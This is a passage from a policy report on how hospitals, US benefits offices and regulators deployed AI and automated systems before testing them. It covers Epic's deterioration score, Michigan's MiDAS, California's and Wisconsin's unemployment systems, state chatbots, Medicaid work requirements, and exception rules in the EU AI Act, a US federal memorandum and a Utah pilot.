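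Models that predicted which patients would get worse did only slightly better. By its last update in 2022, a BMJ review by Wynants and colleagues covered 606 new prediction models or tests of existing ones. They judged 545 to have a high risk of bias, most often because the study had too few patients, and 29 to have a low risk. The better ones included QCovid, which, like RECOVERY, benefited from existing records. Researchers built it from the linked medical records of millions of people in England.

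### A risk score already on the wards

Epic, a large supplier of electronic records to American hospitals, sells a score called the deterioration index. It uses a patient's age, vital signs, blood tests and nurses' assessments to estimate the risk that the patient will soon need intensive care or die. Epic had built the score before COVID-19 existed, and in spring 2020 hospitals began using it for COVID-19 patients, although no one outside the company had yet published a test of how well it worked on them. The score was easy to adopt because it was already part of software the hospitals owned.

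Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan later checked the score on 392 COVID-19 admissions to their own hospital. In 103 of these, the patient went on to need intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The score had a respectable AUC of 0.79. About one in seven patients had a very high score, and 74 per cent of those, roughly 41, deteriorated. A hospital that relied on the high score alone would therefore have missed about six in ten of the patients who deteriorated.

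This was a useful result from a single hospital, but it came after staff elsewhere were already using the score. The study measured how well the score ranked patients, but left open the more important question of whether patients do better when staff can see it. A good score may change nothing if nurses have already noticed that a patient is getting worse, and it may do harm if staff pay less attention to patients with low scores.

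Hospitals could have answered this cheaply by drawing lots to decide which wards' staff would see the score first. On the other wards, the software would have calculated the score without displaying it. The records system would have supplied the deaths and transfers to intensive care for both groups.

### What hospitals check now

Hospitals now test AI more often, but many still don't. A national survey of American hospitals by Nong and colleagues, published in Health Affairs in January 2025, found that 65 per cent used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their records system. Of those hospitals, 61 per cent had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44 per cent had checked it for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to check, so patients at poorer hospitals are more likely to have an unchecked model used in their care. In September 2025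 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance recommending that hospitals test AI tools locally and keep monitoring them.

There are also good randomised trials of medical AI now. The largest well-known one, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to have their breast scans read either by two radiologists or with the help of AI, which decided which scans needed a second reader. Results published in 2025 showed that the AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings and had 29 per cent more cancers detected. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is how many women developed cancer between screenings. The Lancet reported in January 2026 that the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but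 the result makes it unlikely that AI was missing dangerous tumours. The trial had started recruiting nearly five years earlier, in April 2021.

### Why drugs got trials and software rarely did

Regulation partly explains why hospitals tested drugs more carefully than AI tools. A company must run trials before it can sell a new drug, so hospitals, universities and drug companies already had people who knew how to run them. A hospital could switch on a risk score in its records system without asking any regulator. But regulation can't be the whole explanation, because doctors could already prescribe dexamethasone and hydroxychloroquine, both old drugs, without any trial, and many did.

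A shared protocol probably mattered more. The teams that built AI models each used their own data and their own measure of success, so nobody could rank the results. Drug research without a common plan had the same problem, as the 26 small hydroxychloroquine trials show. RECOVERY's organisers, like the charity behind Botswana's phone-tutoring trial, could move quickly partly because they built on earlier work. They copied a simple design from a 1980s heart-attack trial, and Britain already paid for a network of research staff in hospitals.

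Software is also harder to test than a drug. Dexamethasone is the same in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy changes with the scanners, patients and stage of the epidemic. Hu and colleagues point out that as doctors learned more about the disease, they became less inclined to put patients on ventilators early. By summer, a model trained in March to predict who would need a ventilator was therefore predicting decisions that doctors no longer made. A supplier may also update its software during a trial.

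Alerts are also difficult to test because they change how staff treat everyone on the ward, whereas a drug goes to one patient. A fair trial of an alert usually has to assign whole wards randomly, which takes more patients because those on the same ward tend to have similar results. The usual correction multiplies the number of patients by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per ward and *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between wards. RECOVERY's organisers wanted 6,000 patients to detect a fall in deaths from 20 to 16 per cent. With 100 patients per ward and a *ρ* of 0.01, a ward-by-ward trial would need about twice as many.

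Twelve thousand patients is a lot, but RECOVERY recruited 11,303 in its first twelve weeks. Such trials can also test devices. Buccheri and colleagues describe TASTE, which tested devices that suck out the blood clot during treatment for a heart attack. Nearly all its data came from a national register that Swedish heart clinics already filled in. It recruited 7,244 patients in under three years and found that the procedure did not reduce deaths. Swedish doctors then largely stopped using it.

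An AI tool inside a hospital's records system is well suited to a fast trial, since the system can assign the wards, switch the tool on and record what happens. In 2020, nobody had the authority to ask for one before the hospitals switched the tool on. A health service could fill that gap before the next emergency by agreeing a standard protocol for software trials, with the main outcome already chosen and a list of hospitals willing to take part.

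## Benefits offices in the United States: the 2020 surge and the 2027 deadlines

American benefits offices installed new software in a hurry in 2020, and many are doing so again now. In 2020 they were responding to a surge in claims for unemployment insurance, which replaces part of people's wages after they lose a job. Now they are responding to a 2025 law that changes two programmes for people on low incomes. The law will require many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, to show that they work, study or volunteer. It will also charge states that make too many payment errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps people buy food. States run all three programmes under federal rules.

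The results in 2020 depended heavily on what each state let its software do. California used a fraud check to stop payments on 1.1 million claims, more than half of which turned out to be legitimate. Wisconsin used a model that could approve claims but not refuse them, and it helped clear a backlog of 770,000.

### Too many claims and too few staff

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how states coped. Amy Perez, one of the four who wrote it, had led the federal labour department's work on modernising unemployment insurance, so the group has inside knowledge of these offices and may sympathise with them.

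Early in the pandemic, states received between 11 and 33 times as many new claims as in the three months before. Federal funding for running the offices depends on the number of claims, which had just been at a historic low, so the offices had few staff when the surge began. Minnesota calculated that it needed about 4,000 people and had 1,500. Hiring helped less than managers hoped, because new staff need six to eight weeks of training from experienced staff. After California hired more people, some tasks took two to five times as long.

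Before the pandemic, about 90 per cent of first payments arrived within three weeks. That share fell to nearly 50 per cent and did not rise above 80 per cent again until 2023. Around 250,000 early applicants waited more than 70 days. The share of sampled decisions that federal auditors found correct and properly explained dropped from over 80 per cent to below 60. Criminals took between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 per cent of all the benefits states paid.

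Offices were therefore paying eligible people too late and fraudsters too easily. Extra checks would reduce fraud but lengthen the queue, and faster payment would let more fraud through. Software seemed to offer a way to reduce both fraud and delays.

### Michigan's false accusations

States already had a warning about automated fraud detection. In 2013 Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which private companies had built for $47 million. Over the next two years the state accused about 40,000 people of fraud and seized millions of dollars from their wages and tax refunds. Later analysis found that 93 per cent of the system's fraud findings were wrong, and most had taken effect without human review.

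After nearly a decade of litigation, more than 8,000 claimants shared a $20 million settlement, an average of at most about $2,500 each. According to Ho and colleagues, the companies paid only about $180,000 in a separate federal case. Michigan introduced MiDAS when there was no surge in claims, so more time does not guarantee that an office will test a system properly.

In 2020 many states bought new fraud-detection software from suppliers including Google, Deloitte and Pondera, which Thomson Reuters owns. Some of the software had weaknesses unrelated to its accuracy. In Ohio, a subcontractor who could remove fraud flags from applications sold this as a service on Instagram.

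### California's 1.1 million stopped claims

In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) hired a consultant to look for signs of fraud in nearly 10 million claims. The consultant flagged 1.1 million, and EDD stopped paying them without telling the claimants first. *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a review by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, reports that claimants then had to prove their identity through a new online service or lose their accounts. Of the flagged claims, 600,000, or 55 per cent, proved legitimate, and those claimants went several weeks without payment.

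The service was ID.me, which can compare a person's face with the photograph on an identity document. Face matching has critics, and civil liberties groups later sued New York's labour department for records about its use of ID.me. In California, 409,000 people had verified their identity by 18 February 2021, 454,000 had never opened the email asking them to, and 71,000 had given up or failed, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. The number of confirmed claimants later rose by almost 200,000, so failing to reply by February was poor evidence of fraud.

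Nobody knows how many of the remaining 500,000 claims were fraudulent. Some claimants may have run out of benefits by then and had little reason to reply, and others may have given up in frustration. At least 55 per cent of the flags were therefore false, and probably more, the same pattern as with the exam software.

The California Legislative Analyst's Office thinks EDD should have given people 30 days to prove their identity before it cut them off. If all 500,000 unconfirmed claims were fraudulent, four more weeks at the average state benefit of $330 would have paid criminals about $660 million, not counting federal top-ups. That is only about 3 per cent of the $20 billion that the state suspected it had lost to fraud. A legitimate claimant who missed three weeks of benefits went without about $1,000.

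EDD could also have learned most of this before acting. If staff had phoned a random 1,000 of the flagged claimants and checked their documents, they would have found that about half or more were legitimate, with a margin of error of three percentage points. They could then have stopped only the claims with the strongest evidence of fraud. EDD had already made a similar mistake in September 2020, when it told its bank to freeze 344,000 claimants' debit cards without a plan for unfreezing the legitimate ones.

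### Unopened mail

California's larger failure was in handling documents, not in prediction. During the pandemic, EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, mostly because identity documents had not reached its staff in time. But each field office had about 450 pounds of unopened mail, so many of these claimants had probably sent their documents. Fewer than 1 per cent of callers to EDD's phone lines reached a person.

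About 200,000 of the 3.4 million people disqualified appealed, and the appeals board overturned EDD's decision in 78 per cent of cases. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so that rate doesn't apply to everyone disqualified. Appeals reversed the decision for about 156,000 people, fewer than one in twenty of those disqualified, and an appeals system can't be the main protection when so few people use it.

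Legislators did not find out at the time. They had ordered weekly reports on the number of people EDD found ineligible, and EDD reported 705,000 up to June 2021. EDD left out the 3.4 million because they had missed a procedural step rather than failed the eligibility rules. A legislature that asks for an AI system's error rate could get an equally incomplete answer if it does not say which refusals to count.

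### A model that could only approve

Wisconsin hired more than 1,300 extra staff and still had 770,000 claims waiting. Many were on hold because the office could not immediately confirm some fact, such as why the person had left their job. With Google's help, the state trained a model on four million claims that its staff had already decided. The model scored each held claim by how likely staff were to approve it. The system lifted the hold on claims with high scores and left those with low scores in the queue for a person to decide, so the model never refused a claim.

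The state says the backlog was gone within a month. State auditors found that weekly error rates over the six months ranged from 5.5 to 26.8 per cent, although the head of the unemployment division had said the AI had taught itself all the eligibility rules and "made no mistakes". They also found that the department had no proper way of monitoring accuracy after its initial tests. When the auditors asked for continuing tests, the department replied that the model needed retraining only if the law or policy changed.

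The system lifted 169,257 holds between December 2020 and June 2021. At the auditors' error rates, it got about 9,000 to 45,000 of them wrong. Ho and colleagues estimate that it handled less than a quarter of the holds lifted in that period, so staff probably deserve much of the credit for clearing the queue. They also note that 29 to 33 per cent of human decisions failed the federal audit, but that measure counts poor explanations as well as wrong answers, so it is not a fair comparison with the system's error rate.

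Wisconsin's design was still much better than Michigan's or California's. A wrong approval costs the state money, some of which it can recover, but a wrong refusal can leave a family unable to pay the rent. When a hurried system is limited to approvals, the office that chose to hurry bears the cost of its mistakes.

A model trained on past decisions may also learn the office's mistakes along with the rules. California's appeals board overturned more than half of the refusals that workers appealed between 2019 and 2021, compared with less than a quarter in other states. A model trained on California's files would probably have learned to refuse eligible people, and it would have looked accurate in any test that compared its decisions with those files.

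### Chatbots in 25 states

By the middle of 2020 nearly three quarters of states had launched chatbots to relieve their phone lines, where callers in some states waited eight hours or more. Five years later, Ho and colleagues found chatbots on the websites of 25 states and asked each one three questions about unemployment insurance. Fourteen gave a helpful answer on how to file a claim, eight on which documents to bring, and six on whether someone who quits because of ill health can claim benefits. Georgia had advertised that its chatbot identified requests correctly 99 per cent of the time, but the chatbot could not answer the question about documents. New York's chatbot, which had helped to win an innovation award, answered none of the three.

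Most of these chatbots matched the user's words to a list of prepared answers. Five used generative AI, which writes a new answer each time, and they did much better on the three questions. The researchers then asked these five chatbots eleven harder questions.

| State | Correct | Wrong, contradictory or unverifiable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Mississippi | 10 | 1 | 0 |
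| Florida | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Michigan | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| South Dakota | 3 | 3 | 5 |

None of the five chatbots accepted the suggestion, in a trap question, that anyone unhappy at work can quit and claim benefits. Most of their mistakes involved arithmetic and dates. Florida requires claimants to have earned at least one and a half times their best quarter's pay in total. Its chatbot stated this rule correctly, then told a person who had earned $7,000 in total and $3,000 in their best quarter that they had not earned enough, although they needed only $4,500.

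A person who believes such an answer may never apply, which leaves no record of a refusal. They also usually cannot hold the office to that answer, because American courts rarely make the government honour wrong advice from its staff and would probably treat a chatbot's advice the same way. The old chatbots' failures were at least obvious to users, who could look elsewhere.

The audit was small, and the newest language models are much better at arithmetic than those available in mid-2025. The more lasting finding is that an outside team needed only a few questions to find faults that awards and satisfaction surveys had not revealed.

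### How the tax service tested its phone lines

A chatbot that is wrong one time in eleven might still be better than call-centre staff, but nobody can tell, because no federal system measures whether unemployment call centres give correct answers. When independent researchers phoned state unemployment agencies in 2021, they reached a live person less than 40 per cent of the time. Call centres also tend to use the newest staff.

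The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, has measured its phone advice for decades. It opened its phone lines in 1974. In 1978 Congress asked its auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to find out how many calls got through, how long people waited and how many answers were right. The first small test found 87 per cent of answers correct. By 1987, after GAO had asked more and better questions, it found 38 per cent of answers wrong or incomplete. The advice may have become worse, but the harder test probably explains part of the drop.

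The IRS objected to GAO's methods, and in 1988 it set up its own system of test calls, designed to be closer to what taxpayers ask. GAO checked that system the next year and found it reliable. By 2008 the error rate had fallen to 9 per cent, though callers were waiting longer, and in 2023 the IRS reported 90.4 per cent accuracy. The IRS had an incentive to choose easy questions, but outside auditors could check them.

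The IRS also used these tests to judge automation. In 1989 it tried an "expert system", software that prompted staff with the next question to ask a caller. Early results suggested accuracy had improved by 21 per cent. But GAO pointed out the IRS had not checked whether staff had used the software properly, or at all, so nobody could tell what had caused the improvement. The White House budget office refused to pay for more until the IRS had tested it further.

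Ho and colleagues argue that the US Constitution requires this kind of testing. Courts decide whether an official procedure is fair partly by weighing the risk that it will wrongly take something from a person, and an office that has never measured its errors doesn't know that risk. Judges have not yet generally adopted this argument, but testing is useful even if the Constitution doesn't require it. A state could give the same hundred questions to its chatbot and its call centre every month, at little cost, and publish both scores.

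### The Medicaid timetable

The work requirement applies mainly to adults covered by the Affordable Care Act's Medicaid expansion, about 20 million people. They must work, volunteer or do similar activities for at least 80 hours a month, or study at least part-time, unless they are exempt, for instance because they are "medically frail". States must check at least every six months, using existing data where they can before asking people for documents.

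| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 December 2025 | The federal government issues outline guidance |
| 1 May 2026 | Nebraska starts early |
| 1 June 2026 | The federal government publishes the detailed rule |
| 13 November 2026 | It offers states six more months before anyone loses coverage |
| 11 December 2026 | States must decide whether to accept |
| 1 January 2027 | The requirement takes effect |
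| 1 July 2027 | States that accepted the delay can start ending coverage |
| October 2027 | States with high SNAP error rates start paying a share of benefits |

The detailed rule came out on the last day the law allowed, seven months before the deadline, so states had to design their systems without it. In March 2026, 21 states had not yet defined medical frailty, according to KFF Health News' *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements*, which reports a survey of 42 states and Washington, D.C. More than half said they had too little time to connect new sources of data. Nebraska drew up its own list of thousands of qualifying conditions before the rule came out.

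The rule relaxes some demands while states catch up. Until the end of 2027, a state can accept a person's own statement where reliable data are lacking, according to KFF's *CMS Requires More Restrictive Definition of Medical Frailty*. If a state can't confirm that somebody meets the requirement, it must write to them and allow 30 days for a reply (The Washington Times, 2026), a protection that claimants in California did not have in 2020.

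### Free help from the suppliers

Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Imposing Medicaid Work Requirements for Expansion Populations* (2026) puts the average cost of the new systems at $15 million per state, or about $645 million for 43 programmes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, has $200 million in grants to offer. CMS (2026) also announced that technology companies had committed more than $600 million of support, which The Washington Times describes as discounted and free services.

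The stated value of this help is more than the bill, but a discount is worth its stated value only if the full price was reasonable, and suppliers set their own prices. The companies are also likely to be paid for years after the discount ends, because live cases are hard to move to another system. Before accepting the help, a state should therefore ask for terms that set the full price after the discount and let it take its records away in a usable form. Such terms are easier to get while several companies still want the work.

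In a March survey by KFF, a health policy organisation, only six states said they planned to use AI, for tasks such as processing documents or comparing data from different sources. Maryland and New Mexico wanted it to analyse medical claims. Arkansas, Missouri and Oklahoma planned to have it deal directly with people on Medicaid and help them find and upload the right papers. The number of states may have grown since the suppliers made their offer in June.

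Helping people upload payslips is one of the safer uses of AI in a benefits office, if those who struggle with it can phone or visit instead. Using AI to find frail people from their medical claims is riskier, since someone who has avoided the doctor because of the cost will have few claims on record and may look healthier than they are.

### Nebraska's first months

Nebraska's work requirements for Medicaid expansion members took effect on 1 May 2026, eight months before the deadline. The state planned to check existing members only when their coverage came up for renewal (Nebraska DHHS, *New Medicaid Work Requirements Take Effect for Expansion Members Friday*, 2026). The first renewals were due on 31 July, and the last are due in June 2027. According to Michigan Public (2026), the state runs its own eligibility system and can confirm that about three quarters of people meet the requirement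 without asking them for anything.

That leaves a quarter who have to respond. Suppose a state checks 10,000 people, of whom 9,000 meet the requirement or are exempt. Its data confirm 7,500 of these, so the other 1,500 must send in papers. If a third of them miss the letter or send the wrong form, 500 people lose coverage although they qualify, in addition to the 1,000 who don't. Better data matching reduces the number of people who must reply, but whether the rest keep their coverage still depends on letters, phones and staff.

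Nebraska gave its Medicaid Advisory Committee the first figures on its work requirement in September. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) concludes that coverage losses were beginning to mount because of red tape. Galewitz (2026) reached the same conclusion in late November in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*. Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) describes how the state told a cancer patient that he had lost his coverage. Similarly, when Arkansas briefly tried work rules, most of the people who lost coverage had failed to file papers correctly.

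This early evidence comes from one state and covers only the first few monthly groups. Critics of the policy had predicted this result, which is a reason to check the figures carefully but not to dismiss them. Supporters expect the requirement to move people out of poverty and save about $325 billion over ten years. Neither side can yet show how the requirement has affected employment.

Nebraska's timetable offers a good way to find out. People whose coverage came up for renewal in June 2026 did not face the requirement, but those due for renewal in July did. Renewal dates depend largely on when somebody first applied, so the two groups should be similar. Researchers could compare how many in each group were still insured and how many were working six months later.

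Other states can't wait for that study. Georgetown Center for Children and Families points out that for Nebraska and 15 other states, the only enrolment figures on this group are federal ones, which arrive six months late. A fall in enrolment in August 2026 would show up in February 2027, two months after other states had to choose whether to delay.

### Six months without ending coverage

The delay gives states until 30 June 2027 to test and improve their systems without denying or ending anyone's coverage for failing the work requirement, according to Landi (2026), in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*. States must still ask people about work and try to verify the answers. Casolo (2026), in *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*, reports that by 20 November four states, including California and Connecticut, planned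 to use the extra time.

A state can test its new system much as hospitals could have tested Epic's risk score, by running it on real people, recording everyone it would have dropped and finding out whether it was right. Staff would need to contact a random sample of about 400 of those people by phone or in person and settle each case properly. The state could then estimate the share wrongly dropped to within about five percentage points. Separate samples of people with disabilities, people without internet access and people who speak little English would show whether the system wrongly drops them more often.

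The test could lead a state to overestimate how many people will fail to reply once their coverage is at stake, because people may ignore a letter that carries no penalty. But staff can still learn which employers' records are missing and which letters people don't understand, and both problems are easier to fix before July.

The delay does not require states to do any of this. A state could wait out the six months and start ending coverage in July with a system no better tested than it is now. The federal government could have required states that took the extra time to publish how many people their systems would have wrongly dropped.

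### Refusals that don't count as errors

SNAP has long had a measure of payment errors, and under the 2025 law states can owe much more because of them. From October 2027, a state with an error rate of 6 per cent or more must pay between 5 and 15 per cent of the cost of benefits, which the federal government has until now paid in full. States with the very highest rates get up to two years longer before they must start paying.

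The payment error rate covers overpayments and underpayments to households that receive SNAP, so it leaves out households that the state wrongly refuses. The federal government measures wrongful refusals separately. In 2023, 45 per cent of the refusals and terminations it checked were improper, up from 34 per cent in 2019. That figure includes cases in which the decision may have been right but the office did not follow the rules or explain it properly. Ho and colleagues note that states face no financial penalty for improper refusals and terminations.

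An invented example shows how this could affect a tool that looks for errors. An office pays 1,000 households $300 a month each, and $15,000 of the $300,000 total is paid in error. It also has 100 doubtful applications for $300 each, 70 from people who are eligible and 30 from people who are not.

| What the office does with the doubtful applications | Benefits paid | Paid in error | Error rate | Eligible households refused |
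|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves them all | $330,000 | $24,000 | 7.3% | 0 |
| Refuses them all | $300,000 | $15,000 | 5.0% | 70 |
| Checks each one correctly | $321,000 | $15,000 | 4.7% | 0 |

If the whole state had an error rate of 7.3 per cent, it would owe 5 per cent of its benefit costs, or $16,500 a month for an office like this one. Refusing all the doubtful applicants avoids that charge but turns away 70 eligible families. Careful checking does better on every measure, but it needs staff with time to do it.

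Software meant to reduce payment errors can lead to eligible people being refused benefits, even if nobody intends it. If a state tests the software only on its payment error rate, the supplier can succeed by making the software flag more files. Caseworkers who see a flag may then ask for another document, and some eligible people will not manage to send it. States can guard against this by having staff re-examine a random sample of refusals as well as payments, and by judging the software on both.

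### Checking every file with fewer staff

The strongest argument for AI in these offices is that it can look at every case. Federal audits of unemployment decisions use samples of 60 to 100. More than a third of the time, a sample of 100 would contain no example of a fault that affects one decision in a hundred. Software that reads every file before payment could find such faults early, including families getting less than they should, and leave staff to deal with difficult cases. It could also save time. Nevada is working with Google on a tool that reads transcripts of appeal hearings and recommends a decision, and expects it to cut the time for a ruling from several hours to five minutes.

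Earlier automation in SNAP offices had weaker results. When Connecticut introduced software to prepare benefit renewals in 2021, decisions took longer on average, and something similar happened in Georgia. Officials thought that poor training had made staff distrust the software and repeat its work. Some workers thought its notes were written by a colleague who was avoiding work.

Nevada's tool raises the opposite worry, that staff will trust it too much. Officials promise that a person will review every recommendation, but someone who spends five minutes on a case that used to take several hours has not read the full transcript and is only checking whether the AI's account sounds plausible. A former labour department official told a reporter it was "a little bit concerning" to give ready-made recommendations to staff under pressure to clear a backlog. Michigan has a similar contract with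 Google. A system whose recommendations staff must approve is safer than MiDAS, which sent out most of its accusations unreviewed, but how much safer depends on whether staff have time to disagree.

Staff time is getting scarcer. Since October 2026 states have had to pay three quarters of the cost of running SNAP, up from half, so every caseworker now costs a state 50 per cent more. Alaska was already short of staff in 2023, when it had 142 people deciding SNAP applications but needed nearly 200, and it met the 30-day legal deadline only 39 per cent of the time. The federal government has also cut staff and support. In 2021 it sent teams of specialists to help 36 states modernise their unemployment systems, but in 2023 Congress took back half of the $2 billion that funded this work.

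Federal food-aid rules appear to require a civil servant to make the final decision on every case, and a 2023 study for the Agriculture Department read them that way. The department's February 2025 guidance on advanced automation hardly mentions this duty and mainly requires states to report major changes. The duty therefore remains, but nobody has set out how much time or information the civil servant must have.

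If 20 caseworkers with seven hours each handle 1,400 files a day, they can spend six minutes on each file. If the office loses five of them, that drops to four and a half minutes. Suppose the office then uses AI to pick out 140 files for a proper half-hour review. That leaves about 100 seconds for each of the other 1,260 files, which is too little time to check a file before signing it.

An office in that position would do better to admit that staff can't review everything and choose what they must review. It could let software approve straightforward cases, as Wisconsin did, and have caseworkers review every proposed refusal or cut. Checking a few dozen randomly chosen approvals a day would show whether the software was paying the wrong people. Under the payment error rule, though, the state would lose money for wrong approvals and earn nothing for reviewing refusals carefully.

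## Rules that let AI into service before it is fully checked

In 2020, American hospitals could start using an untested risk score without asking a regulator. Lawmakers have since begun to require checks on AI before public bodies use it, with exceptions for urgent cases. The European Union allows national regulators to let a system into use early, American federal agencies can waive their own safety requirements, and Utah lets companies try AI on patients for a limited period. These exceptions differ most in who grants them and in what must be learned about the AI while they last.

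### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software that decides who gets public benefits, marks exams or watches students for cheating. Before a supplier can sell such a system, somebody must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Article 46 allows an exception. Its first paragraph, which activeMind.legal's *Article 46* reproduces, sets the grounds and the time limit, and later paragraphs add further conditions:

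1. Somebody sends a justified request to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale.
2. The regulator may agree only for exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets.
3. The regulator must conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 46 postpones the formal proof but does not lower the standard.
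4. Permission covers one specific system in one country, for a limited period while the assessment continues.
5. The regulator informs the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If the Commission then finds the permission unjustified, the regulator must withdraw it.

Police and civil protection authorities have a faster route. When public security urgently requires it, or somebody's life is in imminent danger, they can start using a system and request permission during or soon after its use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the system's results and outputs. This rule is strict on paper, but it comes too late for some harms, such as when the system has already led officers to search the wrong house.

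A long queue is not among the grounds for using AI before it is fully checked. A benefits office with hundreds of thousands of claims waiting, or an exam regulator with no exam papers to mark, would probably not qualify unless it could show that delay endangered people's health. Either could instead use Article 60, which allows tests in real conditions for up to six months, renewable once. The tests need a plan approved by the AI regulator, people's informed consent and decisions that staff can reverse. Consent is a weak protection for claimants who need the money, so the benefits office would also have to decide claims in the usual way for anyone who declined.

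Permission under Article 46 may also save less time than it appears to. Of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside inspector. Suppliers of benefits and exam software assess their own products, so permission would let them postpone a check they were due to carry out themselves.

### An exception that arrived before the rule

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and postponed them.

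| Part of the AI Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | In force since February 2025. A new ban on AI that makes fake intimate images started on 2 December 2026 |
| Article 46 | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses such as benefits and exams | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Start on 2 August 2028 |
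| High-risk systems for public authorities that are already in service when the duties start | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

Article 46 came into force 16 months before most of the duties it allows exceptions to, so an office that wants to use an unchecked benefits system today does not need the exception. The delayed duties include human oversight and the assessment of effects on fundamental rights, which public authorities must complete before they use a high-risk system (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*). The delay also affects exam marking, as Euronews (2025) noted when the Commission proposed it. Data protection law still applies and restricts decisions that software makes alone.

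The EU gave a fair reason for waiting. The technical standards and national regulators were late, and it is difficult for suppliers to prove that they meet unfinished standards. But the delay works as an emergency exemption for everyone, with no need to apply, give a reason or collect evidence. It also rewards offices and suppliers that act before the deadline. An office that starts using a system on 1 December 2027 has 32 months to comply if the design stays the same, while an office that starts using a new product the next day must comply at once. Suppliers can keep selling an unchanged design after the deadline if they sold at least one unit before it.

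The EU could have kept the original start date for some simple duties. Publishing a list of the systems in use and counting how often staff overturn the systems' decisions do not require a technical standard.

### Waivers in American federal agencies

The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in an AI policy database. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. ML Strategies notes that these include decisions on access to education, housing, credit and jobs.

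For such systems, an agency must run tests before use, complete an impact assessment and keep monitoring the results. It must also train staff, make sure a person can intervene, and offer a remedy or appeal to people affected by a decision. Agencies must pause or stop using AI that falls short, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that they had 365 days to document compliance. That period ended in April 2026, so these duties, unlike the EU's, are already in force.

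Each agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements for a particular system. The officer must first conclude in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must then report the waiver to the budget office and publish it with a justification. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum had a similar waiver process.

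The agency that wants a waiver also decides whether to grant it. Its chief AI officer is not a neutral judge, because the memorandum gives AI leaders the job of speeding up adoption, as Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* describes. A waiver also has no fixed end date. Publication is the main safeguard, but it could come late, because agencies have to publish their lists of AI systems only once a year. If a waiver appears with the list, the public may first hear of it after the emergency is over.

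The memorandum binds federal agencies only, so the state benefits offices preparing for the 2027 deadlines do not have to follow it.

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, bases its requirements on how much harm a system could do rather than how urgently it is needed. Before launching a system, a department must complete a long questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, and publish the result. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision and the department must have a backup for when the system is unavailable. The department must also tell people how they can challenge a decision. Backups and trained reviewers are hard to improvise during an emergency, so it makes sense to require them beforehand.

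### A year of acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health used such an agreement to launch an app whose AI issues acne prescriptions.

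In a pilot, adults in Utah fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, an app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, which exclude pills and do not cover severe acne. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

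Doctors check less as the pilot goes on. The table is based on the company's own account in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | What doctors check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
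| 3 | Everyone after that | A doctor reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, plus every side effect and every case the AI passes to a person | Until the pilot ends |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Stage 3 can't begin before 28 December 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the checks slightly differently, with one doctor in the first stage and a weekly sample in the last.

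The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) adds protections that few emergency rollouts had in 2020. The company may not sell patients' data, and its terms of service may not disclaim liability for harm that the AI's output causes. The state had to see those terms before the launch. Education ministries could have demanded a similar ban on sharing data from the learning apps they recommended.

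Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves federal questions open, including whether the app is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

### What the refill pilot showed

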